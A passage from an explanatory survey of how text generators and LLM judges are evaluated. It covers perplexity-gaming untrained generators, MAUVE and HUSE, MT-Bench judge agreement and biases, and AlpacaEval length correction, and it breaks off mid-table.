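Franca and Tong built four generators from counts of common tokens and phrases, without training a model or using the scorer. Top-64 draws every token at random from the 64 most common. Mirror-5000 draws half a text at random from the 5,000 most common tokens, then copies it to make the other half. The phrase bank joins random picks from the 5,000 most common five-token phrases. Periodic-400 lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is full. Its output is always the same and begins with a comma, "the", a full stop and "to of and a in".

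The table compares the untrained generators (in bold) with human text and some of the study's 12 trained generators, using 1,024 texts of up to 1,024 tokens from each.

| Source of the texts | Generative perplexity | Word-frequency entropy | Overlap between texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (OpenWebText) | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.05 |
| CoBit-M, diffusion | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.55 |
| **Periodic-400** | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.00 |
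| Plaid, diffusion | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.05 |
| ELF-M, diffusion | 22.0 | 5.20 | 0.08 |
| Left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.05 |
| **Mirror-5000** | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.05 |
| **Phrase bank** | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.28 |
| **Top-64** | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.14 |
| MDLM, diffusion | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.04 |

Periodic-400 beat 11 of the 12 trained generators. Its text goes through its 400-token list about two and a half times. The tokens are very hard to predict on the first pass, but they then repeat in the same order, and language models predict such copies well. If GPT-2 large predicted the copies perfectly, the first 400 tokens could have an average perplexity of about 2,000 and the whole text would still score 19.6.

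The result did not depend on the choice of 400. Versions of Periodic with word variety in the range of the trained generators scored between 4.7 and 7.1, far below human text. On a second collection, of short news passages, a list of only 64 tokens scored 29.4, compared with 56.9 for human text and 72.1 for the best trained generator.

### Variety within a text and between texts

Researchers already knew that generative perplexity rewards repetition, so they report word-frequency entropy with it. They compute the entropy of the token frequencies in each text and average it over all texts. The entropy is 0 for a text that repeats one token and log 400, or 5.99, for a text that uses 400 tokens equally often. Periodic-400 comes close to 5.99. But the calculation ignores the order of the tokens, so a word list can score as high as an essay. It also treats each text separately, so a model isn't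 penalized for generating the same text repeatedly.

Generative perplexity and word-frequency entropy can also improve when a collection of fluent text gets worse. *Open CDLM* took 512 passages from OpenWebText, with a perplexity of 15.1 and an entropy of 5.44, and replaced them with 512 copies of one well-chosen passage. Perplexity fell to 6.4 and entropy rose to 5.74, which both count as improvements. Both scores also improved when the passages were replaced with texts stitched together from predictable fragments of unrelated articles. One of these texts jumped from Android programming to professional football.

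*Open CDLM* also proves that, for any collection of texts of equal length, a generator that writes at most three of them can match both scores exactly. Each text is a point on a graph of log-perplexity against entropy, and the collection's scores are the average of all the points. Some triangle with three of the points as corners always contains that average, so some mixture of those three texts has the same scores. Collecting more samples does not help distinguish the generator from the collection, because it only measures the same two averages more precisely.

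This happens to trained generators too. CoBit-M had the best generative perplexity of the 12, and its word-frequency entropy was close to that of human text, but its texts resembled one another. Its Self-BLEU (the last column of the table), which measures how many short word sequences two texts from the same generator share, was about ten times that of human text. As Franca and Tong gave it more sampling steps, its perplexity improved and its texts became more alike.

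A better check is to measure the entropy of the tokens at each position across many texts. Periodic-400 writes the same text every time, so its position-wise entropy is 0. Franca and Tong tried dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of position-wise entropy, which removes the reward for repeating one text. On this score, Mirror-5000 beat every trained diffusion model, because its tokens vary from text to text even though half of them are copies. The proper correction would use the entropy of complete texts, but 1,024 samples are far too few to estimate it, because nearly all of them will be different whether the generator can write a hundred thousand texts or many billions.

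### Rankings that change with the temperature

Ordinary choices of temperature can also determine how models rank. If a generator's divergence from the scorer stays the same and its entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token, its generative perplexity falls by 26%. Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, at three combinations of temperatures between 0.875 and 1. Each combination produced a different ranking, and the researchers considered all the resulting word-frequency entropies reasonable.

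Results from two later papers illustrate the problem. Both papers tested MDLM and Duo with 1,024 sampling steps and scored the output with GPT-2 large. The figures are generative perplexities, with word-frequency entropy in brackets.

| | MDLM | Duo |
|---|---|---|
| Franca and Tong | 110.5 (5.64) | 90.8 (5.43) |
| *Open CDLM* | 42.3 (5.28) | 77.2 (5.54) |

The papers rank the two models in opposite orders, and in each the model with the lower entropy ranks first. The papers may have used different trained copies or sampling settings, but a reader who saw only one paper would have been wrong about the ranking in the other.

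Pynadath and colleagues recommend running each model at many temperatures and plotting perplexity against entropy to compare models at equal entropy. Even then there may be no single winner, because Duo did best at the entropy typical of human text and CANDI at the perplexity typical of human text.

The method assumes that word-frequency entropy ranks generators in the same order as the entropy of complete texts. Periodic-400 is an extreme counterexample, with more word-frequency entropy than any trained generator but no variation between texts. The assumption is more plausible for a single model at neighbouring temperatures, though CoBit-M shows that trained models can violate it too. The curves hardly changed between 50,000 and 1,000,000 training steps. Small models may stop improving early, or generative perplexity may be too crude to detect further improvement.

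### Judges and people on the same generators

Franca and Tong also had four language models judge the texts: Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a DeepSeek model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano and MiniMax-M3. Each judge compared pairs of full-length texts in both orders and could pick either text, "both good" or "both bad". The researchers turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a chess system that adjusts both players' ratings after each game.

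Three of the four judges ranked all the untrained generators below all the trained ones, and Nemotron ranked Periodic-400 last. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, declared a tie in 93% of comparisons, nearly always because it rated both texts as bad, while Nemotron declared a tie in only 22%. Because MiniMax-M3 so rarely picked a winner, its ratings of the sources were almost equal, and the random tokens of Top-64 came third out of 21 sources.

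Nine people then compared the first 35 words of texts from the 12 trained generators and from OpenWebText, without knowing the source of each text. They made 300 usable comparisons. Franca and Tong report a rank correlation of 0.67 between Nemotron's ratings and the human judgments, and a negligible correlation for MiniMax-M3. The other figures here follow from their published scores.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation with human ratings, 12 trained generators |
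|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.67 |
| Generative perplexity | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.52 |
| MiniMax-M3 | about −0.1 |

On trained generators, generative perplexity agreed with people as well as the best judge did, and better than the other three judges. Its ranking of these generators had a correlation of 0.90 with Nemotron's, which falls to 0.46 when the four untrained generators are included. The judge's advantage over generative perplexity comes almost entirely from the untrained generators' texts, which no reader would take seriously.

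That advantage still matters, because researchers who tune their models for a lower score can unintentionally push them towards such texts. CoBit-M may be a mild case. Generative perplexity ranked it first of the 12, but people ranked it ninth. The judge, Nemotron, ranked it third, so using Nemotron instead of the scorer would have corrected little of the error.

The human sample is too small to distinguish sources with similar ratings, such as those near the top of the table. Each source appeared in 41 to 49 comparisons, and any two sources were compared with each other only about four times, so each rating has a margin of error of roughly 100 points or more. With 12 generators, a measured correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.9.

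The raters placed two generators, ELF-M (1628) and Plaid (1594), above real text from OpenWebText (1555). ELF-M's 73-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons, which could easily be luck with so few votes. The preference may also be real, since OpenWebText contains plenty of careless writing that a generator can learn to avoid, and 35 words are too few to show whether a text stays coherent. Nemotron, which was given the full texts, rated human writing more than 500 points above the best generator.

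### What nobody can see in one text

More raters would have made the ratings more precise, but would not have revealed a lack of variety. If each text is scored separately and the scores are averaged, a generator gets its highest possible result by writing only its highest-scoring text, because an average cannot exceed the highest score. This is true whether the scores are likelihoods, a judge's ratings or human votes.

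Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, illustrate this with a generator that can write only one sentence. If the sentence is good, a rater has no reason to mark it down, because the rater can't tell from it that the generator has no others. Hashimoto et al. therefore also use the probability that the generator assigns to each text. A generator with little variety assigns high probabilities to its own few texts and low ones to most human texts, so the probabilities help distinguish its texts from human ones.

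The result is HUSE, the score given earlier for GPT-2's sampling methods. It is twice the error rate of the classifier that distinguishes machine text from human text, so 1 means the classifier does no better than chance and 0 means it is always right. The same calculation with only the crowd workers' ratings gives a quality score. The diversity score is 1 minus the drop from the quality score to HUSE.

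| Task and temperature | Quality | Diversity | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| News headlines, 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies, 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies, 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature greatly improved the ratings of the model's headlines, but the headlines lost most of their variety. When the Buffalo Bills fired their president and general manager, a person wrote the headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office". Workers rated it as highly as the model's own, but at the lower temperature the model would almost never have written it, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to the two jobs.

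The lower temperature is better for someone who needs a single headline, but not for someone who wants many stories or conversations. HUSE cannot be used to evaluate diffusion models because it needs the probability a model assigns to a text, which they cannot supply.

### Comparing whole collections

MAUVE, the measure that gave its name to the paper by Pillutla and colleagues, needs only samples. GPT-2 large converts each human and machine text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters of similar texts, 500 by default. MAUVE then compares the share of human texts in each cluster, $P$, with the share of machine texts, $G$. The generator can make two kinds of error: writing things that people would not write, and failing to write things that they would. To measure both, MAUVE compares each side with a mixture of the two, $M_\lambda =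 \lambda P + (1-\lambda) G$, and computes the point

$$\Big(e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, M_\lambda)},\;\; e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M_\lambda)}\Big)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, usually 5. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. Suppose there are two clusters, with human texts split evenly between them and all machine texts in the first. When $\lambda$ is one half, the mixture puts 75% of its weight on the first cluster and 25% on the second. The divergences are then 0.29 and 0.14, which gives the point (0.24, 0.49). If the two collections matched, every point would be (1, 1) and MAUVE would be 1.

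To test MAUVE, Pillutla and colleagues had 214 crowd workers compare continuations from eight versions of GPT-2, which differed in size and sampling method. MAUVE's rank correlation with the Bradley–Terry scores for how human the text seemed was 0.95, against 0.81 for generative perplexity. MAUVE also correlated better with judgments of how interesting and how sensible the text was. But with only eight generators, a correlation of 0.95 means that two pairs of neighbours in the ranking are swapped, so the comparison between the two measures depends on the positions of a few generators.

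In the study by Franca and Tong, MAUVE separated the untrained generators, which scored 0.010 or less, from the trained ones, which scored at least 0.307. CoBit-M scored lowest among the trained ones. But across the 12 trained generators, MAUVE's correlation with the human ratings was 0.39, well below that of generative perplexity. This does not necessarily count against MAUVE, which is also sensitive to variety, because people who read one opening at a time could not have noticed a lack of it.

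MAUVE's success seems to have less to do with its formula than with its clusters. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, replaced MAUVE's area under the curve with older and simpler divergences and got slightly higher correlations with human ratings in some cases. They also found that deleting every "a", "an" and "the" from a set of human texts hardly changed the scores, and the damaged texts still scored better than those of the largest GPT-2. Cutting the texts to a third of their length changed the scores more, although it does less harm to the grammar.

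*Open CDLM* compares the blind spots of the two measures by editing sets of 512 short human texts.

| Change to the texts | Generative perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 0.960 |
| One chosen text, 512 times | 2.5 | 0.004 |
| 64 texts, 8 times each | 25.7 | 0.057 |
| 256 texts, twice each | 25.9 | 0.887 |
| Four blocks of each text in a new order | 49.6 | 0.954 |
| Every space doubled | 14.3 | 0.073 |

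MAUVE drops sharply when the text loses variety, while generative perplexity stays about the same or improves. Reordering the blocks nearly doubles perplexity but barely changes MAUVE. Doubled spaces would hardly bother a reader, but they severely lower the MAUVE score and improve perplexity.

*Open CDLM* proposes a different measure, Kernel Text Discrepancy, which compares two collections of texts. It adds the average similarity of texts within each collection and subtracts twice the average similarity between the collections. The result is about 0 for two sets of human texts and 1.02 for a single text repeated throughout. But a low value does not guarantee readable text, since a mixture of looping texts and stitched fragments gets 0.029, about the same as LangFlow (0.027). The researchers collected no human ratings to test the measure.

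Franca and Tong's own measure scores the two kinds of error separately. They fit one text compressor to human text and another to the generator's text, then count the extra bits each needs to compress the other's text. The human-text compressor needed only 0.05 extra bits per byte for ELF-M's output, but the ELF-M compressor needed 0.18 for human text. ELF-M's output is therefore realistic but leaves out much of what people write. Raters who see one text at a time should favor such output, and they did rank it first. The compressors use at most the previous two and a half characters as context, so they can detect odd spelling and phrasing but not an incoherent argument.

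These measures often disagree about trained generators. On OpenWebText, four generators each came first on at least one of Franca and Tong's six whole-collection measures. The choice of embedding model affects the ranking more than the choice of formula. Four formulas produced almost the same ranking with the same embeddings, but changing the embedding model moved ELF-M from second place to ninth. Rankings can also change with sample size, as when Duo's MAUVE rank fell from fourth to eighth after the sample grew from 128 texts to 1,024.

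Franca and Tong therefore recommend reporting a judge's ratings for quality, both word-frequency and position-wise entropy for variety, and whole-collection measures that use different representations of the text. They also suggest testing any new metric by checking that it ranks generators like Periodic-400 last.

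## MT-Bench: GPT-4's verdicts compared with human votes

One of the four judges in the diffusion study agreed with people no better than chance, so each judge needs to be checked against human opinion before anyone relies on it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known check, reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure is correct, but it covers only about two thirds of the comparisons.

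### The questions, the raters and the prompt

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, such as writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities. Each question has two turns. In one question, the first turn is a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the second is a request to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

Six models answered all the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. LLaMA-13B was not trained as a chatbot. When asked for three examples of how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, it repeated "increasing the money supply" in slightly different combinations.

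The 58 human raters were mostly graduate students, who earned $20 for 20 questions. They compared two unlabelled answers at a time and cast about 3,000 votes. For some mathematics and reasoning questions, they could see a reference solution.

GPT-4 received nearly the same instructions as the raters. It had to act as an impartial judge, consider factors including helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, and ignore the order and length of the answers. It also had to write a short explanation before choosing A, B or a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

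They also compared judges with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena's first month. The table gives both sets of results.

| Who is compared | Agreement, ties included | Agreement, ties dropped | Comparisons left after dropping ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench, first turn** | | | |
| GPT-4 and a rater | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| Two raters | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| **MT-Bench, second turn** | | | |
| GPT-4 and a rater | 66% | 85% | 65% |
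| Two raters | 67% | 82% | 67% |
| **Chatbot Arena** | | | |
| GPT-4 and a voter | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 and a voter | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude-v1 and a voter | 53% | 84% | 48% |
| **Random verdicts** | 33% | 50% | – |

GPT-4 also agreed well with human raters when it graded answers one at a time from 1 to 10 and the researchers turned the grades into comparisons. On the first turn, it agreed with raters 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 60% when they were included.

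### What the 80% leaves out

The 80% figure comes from the column without ties, which excludes any comparison that either side called a tie, about a third of the total. By the paper's counts, GPT-4 and a rater agreed on only about 30% of the excluded comparisons, and so did two raters. GPT-4 therefore has trouble with ties, but no more than people do. A developer who runs a judge on every item will still get agreement closer to 66% than 85%.

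Many of the remaining comparisons were easy to judge. Five of the 15 pairs of models included LLaMA-13B, which won only 2% of its coding comparisons and 15% of its writing comparisons. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Someone choosing between two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement of about 70%.

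The 80% also includes agreement by chance. Correcting for the random rates in the table turns GPT-4's 85% into a kappa of 0.70 and its 66% into 0.49. For two human raters on the first turn, the kappas are 0.62 and about 0.45. But kappa doesn't correct for easy pairs. A rule that ignored the answers and always picked the model with the better overall record would still beat random guessing.

The comparison with human–human agreement survives all three objections, since the same ties, pairs and chance affect both figures. It is a low bar, though. Zheng and colleagues estimated that a judge that always chose the majority's answer would reach 90% on the first turn without ties and 81% with them, compared with 85% and 66% for GPT-4. (These ceilings are somewhat generous, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority.)

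When raters disagreed with GPT-4, some of the mistakes may also have been theirs. If a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the website showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. It is hard to know how often they were correcting a mistake and how often they were just persuaded, because no comparison group read an equally fluent argument for the wrong answer.

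### Position bias and judging both orders

A judge has position bias if it favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. For example, GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna to a question about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred whichever answer came first, both times because it was "more detailed".

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, then asked three judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders.

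| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favours the first answer | Favours the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Suppose GPT-4 compares two equally good generators and is always shown the same one's output first. If its consistent verdicts split evenly, the first generator wins 62.5% of the comparisons and looks clearly better. Judging both orders removes that advantage but requires twice as many judgments. Choosing the order at random for each item avoids the extra judgments and cancels the bias on average over a large test, but individual verdicts remain unreliable.

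The test was deliberately hard because the two answers were so alike. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts were the same in both orders. Consistency also varied by type of question, with 86% for mathematics and coding but only 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities.

With ties excluded, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed with Arena voters almost as often as GPT-4 did, despite having much stronger position bias. Verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped counted as ties, so this calculation discarded about half of the two models' comparisons, including many they had judged badly. With ties included, they trailed GPT-4 by ten percentage points or more.

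Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people hardly changed.

### Padded lists and wrong sums

Two smaller tests looked for other weaknesses. For the first, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded items in front of the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in two. (Length affects judges in subtler ways as well, which this test could not detect.)

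The second test used ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders. With the normal prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 attempts. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. When GPT-4 solves the question on its own, it gets the right total, $280. As a judge, it read an answer of $295, correctly listed the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295.

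GPT-4's verdicts on mathematics were among its most consistent, but they were often wrong. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to six, though it sometimes copied a mistake from the answers it was judging. The most effective method was to have GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate conversation and then add its solution to the judging prompt, which reduced the failures to three.

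### Twenty-one judges in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the comparison with 21 newer judges from nine companies, producing about 541,000 verdicts. They used 2,391 human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench, RewardBench and *JudgeBench* (2024). RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on difficult questions, and a GPT-4o judge scored just 57% on it when it came out.

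The table shows six of the judges. Retest reliability is how well a judge agrees with itself when it is given the same item again. It is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows any number of raters. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change with the order of the answers. Position bias is how far the win rate for one position lies from 50%, so a value of 0.19 means a split of about 69 to 31.

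| Judge | MT-Bench agreement, human ties dropped | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | Retest reliability | Flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
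| MiniMax M2.7 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Across all 21 judges, MT-Bench agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it. If random verdicts match a third of the time, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The better judges got only about 0.48, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, so the kappa calculation seems to include the ties that the agreement figure leaves out. If so, ties account for about 20 points of the gap and chance for about 17.

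Judges from 2026 agree with MT-Bench's raters about as often as GPT-4 did in 2023. The models have improved a great deal, as their JudgeBench scores show, but the raters disagree with one another often enough to limit how much higher a better judge can score. All 21 judges had an MT-Bench kappa between 0.38 and 0.51, whereas on JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A developer who chose it for its MT-Bench score would have a judge that matches people's preferences reasonably well but is poor at recognising which answer is correct.

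Norman and colleagues turned off or minimised the judges' reasoning before each verdict to keep conditions comparable. Some judges might do better with reasoning, especially on JudgeBench.

### Consistent and wrong

Qwen 3 8B had the highest retest reliability on MT-Bench of any judge tested, 0.992, and also the strongest position bias. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent regardless of the answers' quality, so getting the same verdict over several runs is no evidence that the verdict is right.

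A low position bias can also be misleading. Single verdicts from MiniMax M2.7 are unreliable, because it changed its verdict with the order of the answers almost as often as Qwen 3 8B did. Its position bias was low only because the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a more extreme case among small models that run on a personal computer. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored the same answers three times. LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. On average, LLaMA's scores were 23 points higher than the human scores, and Qwen's were nearly 10 points higher.

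Human disagreement can't explain this, since the average correlation between pairs of the nine people was 0.97. But the answers all came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, so the result may not hold for the better answers that people usually want to compare.

Even a judge that scores an item the same way each time can score it differently when the format changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six judges score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. After conversion to a common scale, the scores matched well on fairly objective tasks but much less well on MT-Bench. Across all tasks, the judges' scores were closest to those of a panel of 12 graduate students on the 0-to-5 scale.

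A judge's scores can also correlate highly with human scores and still differ from them. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, give the example of a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores could have a correlation of 0.95 with human scores and a kappa of only 0.45. So they tested 54 judges in two steps, using 1,994 answers to factual questions. Three experts and each judge compared every answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1.

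Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Han and colleagues then calculated each judge's average kappa with the three experts and compared it with the experts' kappas with each other:

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human kappas. Twenty-three judges were within one standard deviation of the mean, and four were above that range, meaning they agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another. The cutoff is rough because $\sigma$ is calculated from only three kappas, one for each pair of experts.

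The experts' average kappa was 0.80, far above the figure of about 0.45 for MT-Bench's raters. Personal taste matters much less when there is a reference answer, so judges that grade well against one may still be poor at choosing between two essays. A model's rank also had little to do with how advanced it was. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation with the experts, 0.88, while GPT-5's chat version had 0.81.

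### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding whether a judge is good enough to replace a person, which none of these numbers shows directly. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. For each item, the procedure leaves out one rater and counts how many of the others agree with that rater and how many agree with the judge. Whichever has more agreement gets a point, and both get one if they tie.

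Suppose three raters choose A, A and B, and the judge chooses A.

| Rater left out | Others who agree with the judge | Others who agree with the left-out rater | Who gets a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (A) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Both |
| Second (A) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Both |
| Third (B) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Judge |

Let $\rho_j^{\text{judge}}$ be the share of items on which the judge gets a point when rater $j$ is left out, and $\rho_j^{\text{human}}$ the share on which the rater gets one. The judge beats that rater if a statistical test shows that

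$$\rho_j^{\text{judge}} > \rho_j^{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the judge would replace crowd workers and 0.2 when it would replace experts, who cost more. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters. The advantage probability is the average of $\rho_j^{\text{judge}}$ over all raters, which is the chance that the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater.

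A poor judge can have a high advantage probability, because draws count in its favour. If the judge in the example had chosen B, it would have drawn with all three raters and again collected every available point. With three raters and two options, a judge can lose a point only when the raters are unanimous. If the raters and the judge all tossed coins, the judge's advantage probability would be 0.875. A poor judge is less likely to pass the pass-or-fail test, because that test also counts the raters' points.

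Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On every dataset except MT-Bench, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. For MT-Bench, they used 120 items and three of its experts. GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time and had an advantage probability of 0.77, but it did not beat any of the three experts. Each expert had rated only about 82 of the items, so the test could have missed a judge nearly as good as they were. Still, two years after the original paper, Calderon and colleagues could not show that GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4, was an adequate substitute for MT-Bench's own raters.

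### When people barely agree

The test is hardest to interpret when the raters disagree. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a study of how to generate varied arguments, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. To check its judgments, they had 288 people each compare ten pairs from a set of 50, or about 58 people per pair. Two people agreed 56.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and alpha was 0.118. GPT-5-mini chose the majority's favourite in 72% of pairs, and its advantage probability was 0.841.

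With this many raters, one can work out where the 0.841 comes from. When the judge sides with the majority, it does at least as well as any left-out person. When it sides with the minority, it draws with people in that minority and loses to everyone else. So

$$0.841 \approx 0.72 + 0.28 \times m$$

where $m$ is the average size of the minority in the pairs where the judge chose the less popular argument. Solving for $m$ gives about 0.43, so GPT-5-mini mostly went against the majority where opinion was almost evenly split. By the same reasoning, an extra participant would have an advantage probability of about 0.78, and a coin would have at least 0.66. The judge was therefore probably a little better than one more participant. With only 50 pairs, though, its 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

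Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) give a reason for more caution in *AltRA-Test*. Their November 2026 version of the test works even when different people rate different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, a judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. In simulations, judges that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, because the humans agreed so little that replacing a label could hardly reduce agreement. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and alpha in the plastics study is lower than that.

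They ran 18 judges on 20 datasets, though not every judge on every dataset. Judges passed in 35% of the judge-dataset combinations with the default prompt and in 47% with each judge's best prompt. One of the datasets also concerned persuasiveness, and people agreed with one another better on it (alpha of 0.31). None of the 11 judges run on that dataset passed with the default prompt. Replacing one in three human labels with a judge's label reduced alpha to between 0.01 and 0.18.

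## AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard: correcting a judge for length and style

After MT-Bench, developers began to rank generators with a judge alone. The two best-known leaderboards of this kind, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, each use a fixed list of prompts. Every generator answers all of them, and a judge compares each answer with a baseline generator's answer to the same prompt. Each leaderboard ranks generators by their win rate against the baseline. The judge doesn't have to compare new generators with each other, so adding one takes a single pass through the list and costs $10 to $20.

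AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chatbot. By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. For each prompt, the judge was given the baseline's answer and the answer of the model being tested, in random order to cancel position bias, and it output a probability that the tested model's answer was better. The win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

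### What a longer answer is worth

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect of length by changing only the instructions given to a model. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%. Claude 2.1 normally ranked below the open model Mixtral (15.7% against 18.3%), but the request for detail raised its win rate to 24.4%.

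AlpacaEval's designers knew that the judge favored long answers, but they didn't correct for this because the human raters in their data also favored long answers. Developers then gamed the leaderboard in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on human raters.

The correction of Dubois and colleagues is a logistic regression, fitted to the judge's recorded verdicts. For a generator $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$,

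$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{s}\big) \;+\; (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the generator's general advantage over the baseline. $\Delta$ is how much longer the generator's answer is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of $\Delta$, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so extra length makes little difference once an answer is already very long. The last term accounts for how hard each prompt is for the baseline ($\gamma_x$), since some generators do relatively better on prompts that are hard for it.

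After the fit, one sets $\Delta$ to zero for every prompt and averages the probabilities again. The result estimates how often the generator would win if its answers were the same length as the baseline's. This step uses no new answers or judgments, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve when the generator's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's.

Two entries from the March 2024 leaderboard show the effect. Snorkel-Mistral was a small open model that wrote 16 answers to each prompt and kept the best, while Claude 3 Opus was Anthropic's strongest model at the time. The log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, are the quantity inside $\sigma$, and 0 means an even chance. They are approximate here because they treat the average over 805 prompts as one typical prompt.

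| | Snorkel-Mistral | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, relative to the baseline | 28% longer | 32% shorter |
| Original win rate | 34.9% | 29.0% |
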